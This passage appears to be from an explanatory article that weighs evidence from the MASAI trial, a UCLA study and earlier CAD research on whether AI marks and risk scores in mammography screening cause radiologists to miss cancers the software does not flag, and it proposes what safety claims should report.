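Although the total stayed steady, the mix of cancers changed. In situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the milk ducts, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000, while invasive cancers fell from 2.98 to 2.63. That is about 12 more in situ cancers and 11 fewer invasive ones over the 31,186 mammograms that radiologists read with CAD. Marks could produce this pattern by drawing radiologists towards calcium deposits, a common sign of in situ cancer, and away from other signs. But neither change was statistically significant, and the rise in the share of in situ cancers barely was (p = 0.049), so the pattern may be due to chance.

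These studies don't show a large fall in sensitivity, so CAD can't have done drastic harm to the average woman with cancer. But they don't show a clear gain either, although the software could mark cancers that radiologists overlooked. Radiologists could have cancelled the gain by neglecting unmarked cancers. The review instead attributes the lack of a clear gain to false marks, and commercial programs produced one or two of these per case. That fits the British trial and Taplin's study, in which radiologists missed more cancers by dismissing marks on them than by neglecting unmarked ones. The screening figures can't separate the two explanations because they combine marked and unmarked cancers.

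In the randomised trial, one reader with CAD did about as well as two readers, but each method found some cancers that the other missed. These two groups of cancers looked alike under the microscope. A country that switched from one method to the other would find about the same number of cancers, but some of them in different women.

### The Swedish trial

The best evidence on modern AI in screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group without AI, while a risk score determined whether one or two read each mammogram in the AI group. The AI also marked suspicious findings, according to Lund University. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers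 detected with AI.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, counted until the next screening round or for two years after the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The 12% difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The 18% upper limit narrowly met the trial's goal of ruling out a rise of 20% or more.

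Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity and interval-cancer rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and that doctors later found about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed afterwards. Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have gone unnoticed for at least two more years without AI, and some might never have caused harm. Finding these raises sensitivity as the trial measures it, because they count toward both the cancers found and the total. The interval-cancer rate is a stricter test of whether screening misses dangerous cancers, and the gain on that measure is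 smaller and less certain, though the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89).

MASAI makes a large rise in missed cancers very unlikely, but it could not have detected the loss that Taib and colleagues measured, even if that loss had affected every radiologist in the trial. If the program had left 10% of the roughly 420 cancers in the AI group unmarked, and radiologists had found 32 percentage points fewer of them than they would have alone, they would have missed about 13 more cancers. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between two groups with 82 and 93 interval cancers by about that much. Some of the 13 would not have counted as interval cancers, because they would not have caused symptoms within two years.

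Even with those 13 losses, the AI group would have had 76 more cancers detected than the comparison group, instead of 89 more without them. So a screening programme can find more cancers overall while women with unmarked cancers are worse off. If the AI also gives such a woman a low risk score, she loses the second radiologist's reading as well, and nobody can tell her whether two radiologists reading without AI would have found her cancer.

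### Cancers with a low risk score

A low risk score is similar to an image without marks, but it covers the whole examination. *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) describes a study by Iris Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles. They ran Transpara on 26,693 ordinary mammography examinations and 4,824 examinations with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast from several X-ray views.

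The program rated 58.2% of the ordinary examinations as low risk. When the researchers counted a rating of intermediate or elevated risk as a detection, its sensitivity was 94%, so about 6% of the cancers were in the low-risk group. With tomosynthesis, the program rated 68.1% of examinations as low risk, and that group included about 11% of the cancers.

The published counts imply that about 180 of the women with ordinary mammograms had cancer and that the program rated about 11 of them as low risk. That is roughly 0.7 cancers per 1,000 women rated low risk, compared with 6.7 per 1,000 overall. Chen and colleagues report that the cancers the program missed were often small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, even microscopically. They conclude that radiologists "can likely trust low-risk AI results" when women are screened every year.

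Their condition about yearly screening matters because a small cancer that everyone misses may still be small a year later, but British women wait up to three years between screenings.

Another problem is the negative predictive value, the share of women with a clear result who really have no cancer. It was 99.9% for both the program at this threshold and the radiologists, but that doesn't prove either is safe, because so few women have cancer. A program that rated every woman as low risk would score about 99.3%. If radiologists missed all 11 cancers in the low-risk group, the value for that group would still be 99.93%. The measure therefore can't distinguish a radiologist who searches low-risk mammograms carefully from one who hardly looks at them.

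Chen and colleagues measured the program's performance alone, not how radiologists read mammograms after seeing its rating. The Dutch radiologists in the eye-tracking study read low-risk examinations faster. In *The message matters*, volunteers missed fewer cancers when the aid only raised alerts than when it also declared images clear. If radiologists follow the advice to trust low ratings, they may stop finding the 6% of cancers considered an acceptable loss under that advice.

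The hospital can leave fewer cancers in the low-risk group by setting a stricter limit, but the program then flags more women. If it had flagged only the women at elevated risk, it would have flagged 14% of all women and left about 70 of the 180 cancers for the radiologists to find alone. Flagging the women at intermediate risk as well would have left only about 11 cancers, but the program would have flagged 41.8% of all women, whereas radiologists alone recalled 7.2%. Chen and colleagues worry that radiologists might feel compelled to recall many of the healthy women it flags.

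### What a safety claim should report

A software maker or hospital that promises radiologists will catch the cancers the software misses should report what share of those cancers the same radiologists find with and without the software. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers found 39% with the software and 71% without it. An overall gain in sensitivity shows only that the gains on cancers the software marks outweigh the losses on those it misses, and the software's own sensitivity shows only what share of cancers it misses.

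In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, researchers had 315 cancers from two British screening centres read again with CAD. Whether a reader recalled a woman was strongly related to whether the software had marked her mammogram. That alone doesn't show how much of the difference in recall was due to the marks, because unmarked cancers tend to be harder to detect.

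The claim should also come with the number of cancers it is based on. With 14 missed cancers, as in Taib and colleagues' set, a single one changes a reader's score by 7 percentage points. A program that marks 90% of cancers misses 100 in every 1,000, and collecting 1,000 cancers takes about 200,000 screenings at a rate of 5 per 1,000 women. A maker will therefore usually have to pick out cancers that its program missed, as Taib and colleagues did, and should describe how it chose them. Half of the readers should start with the software and half without it, so that a change over time isn't mistaken for an effect of the marks.

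Studies should report readers' results on unmarked images of healthy women alongside the cancer figures, to show how much of the loss in detection comes from readers applying a stricter criterion.

These figures apply to one version of the software at one threshold. The unaided readings should come from radiologists who still regularly read without AI, because any deskilling would lower their unaided score and make the loss look smaller than it is.
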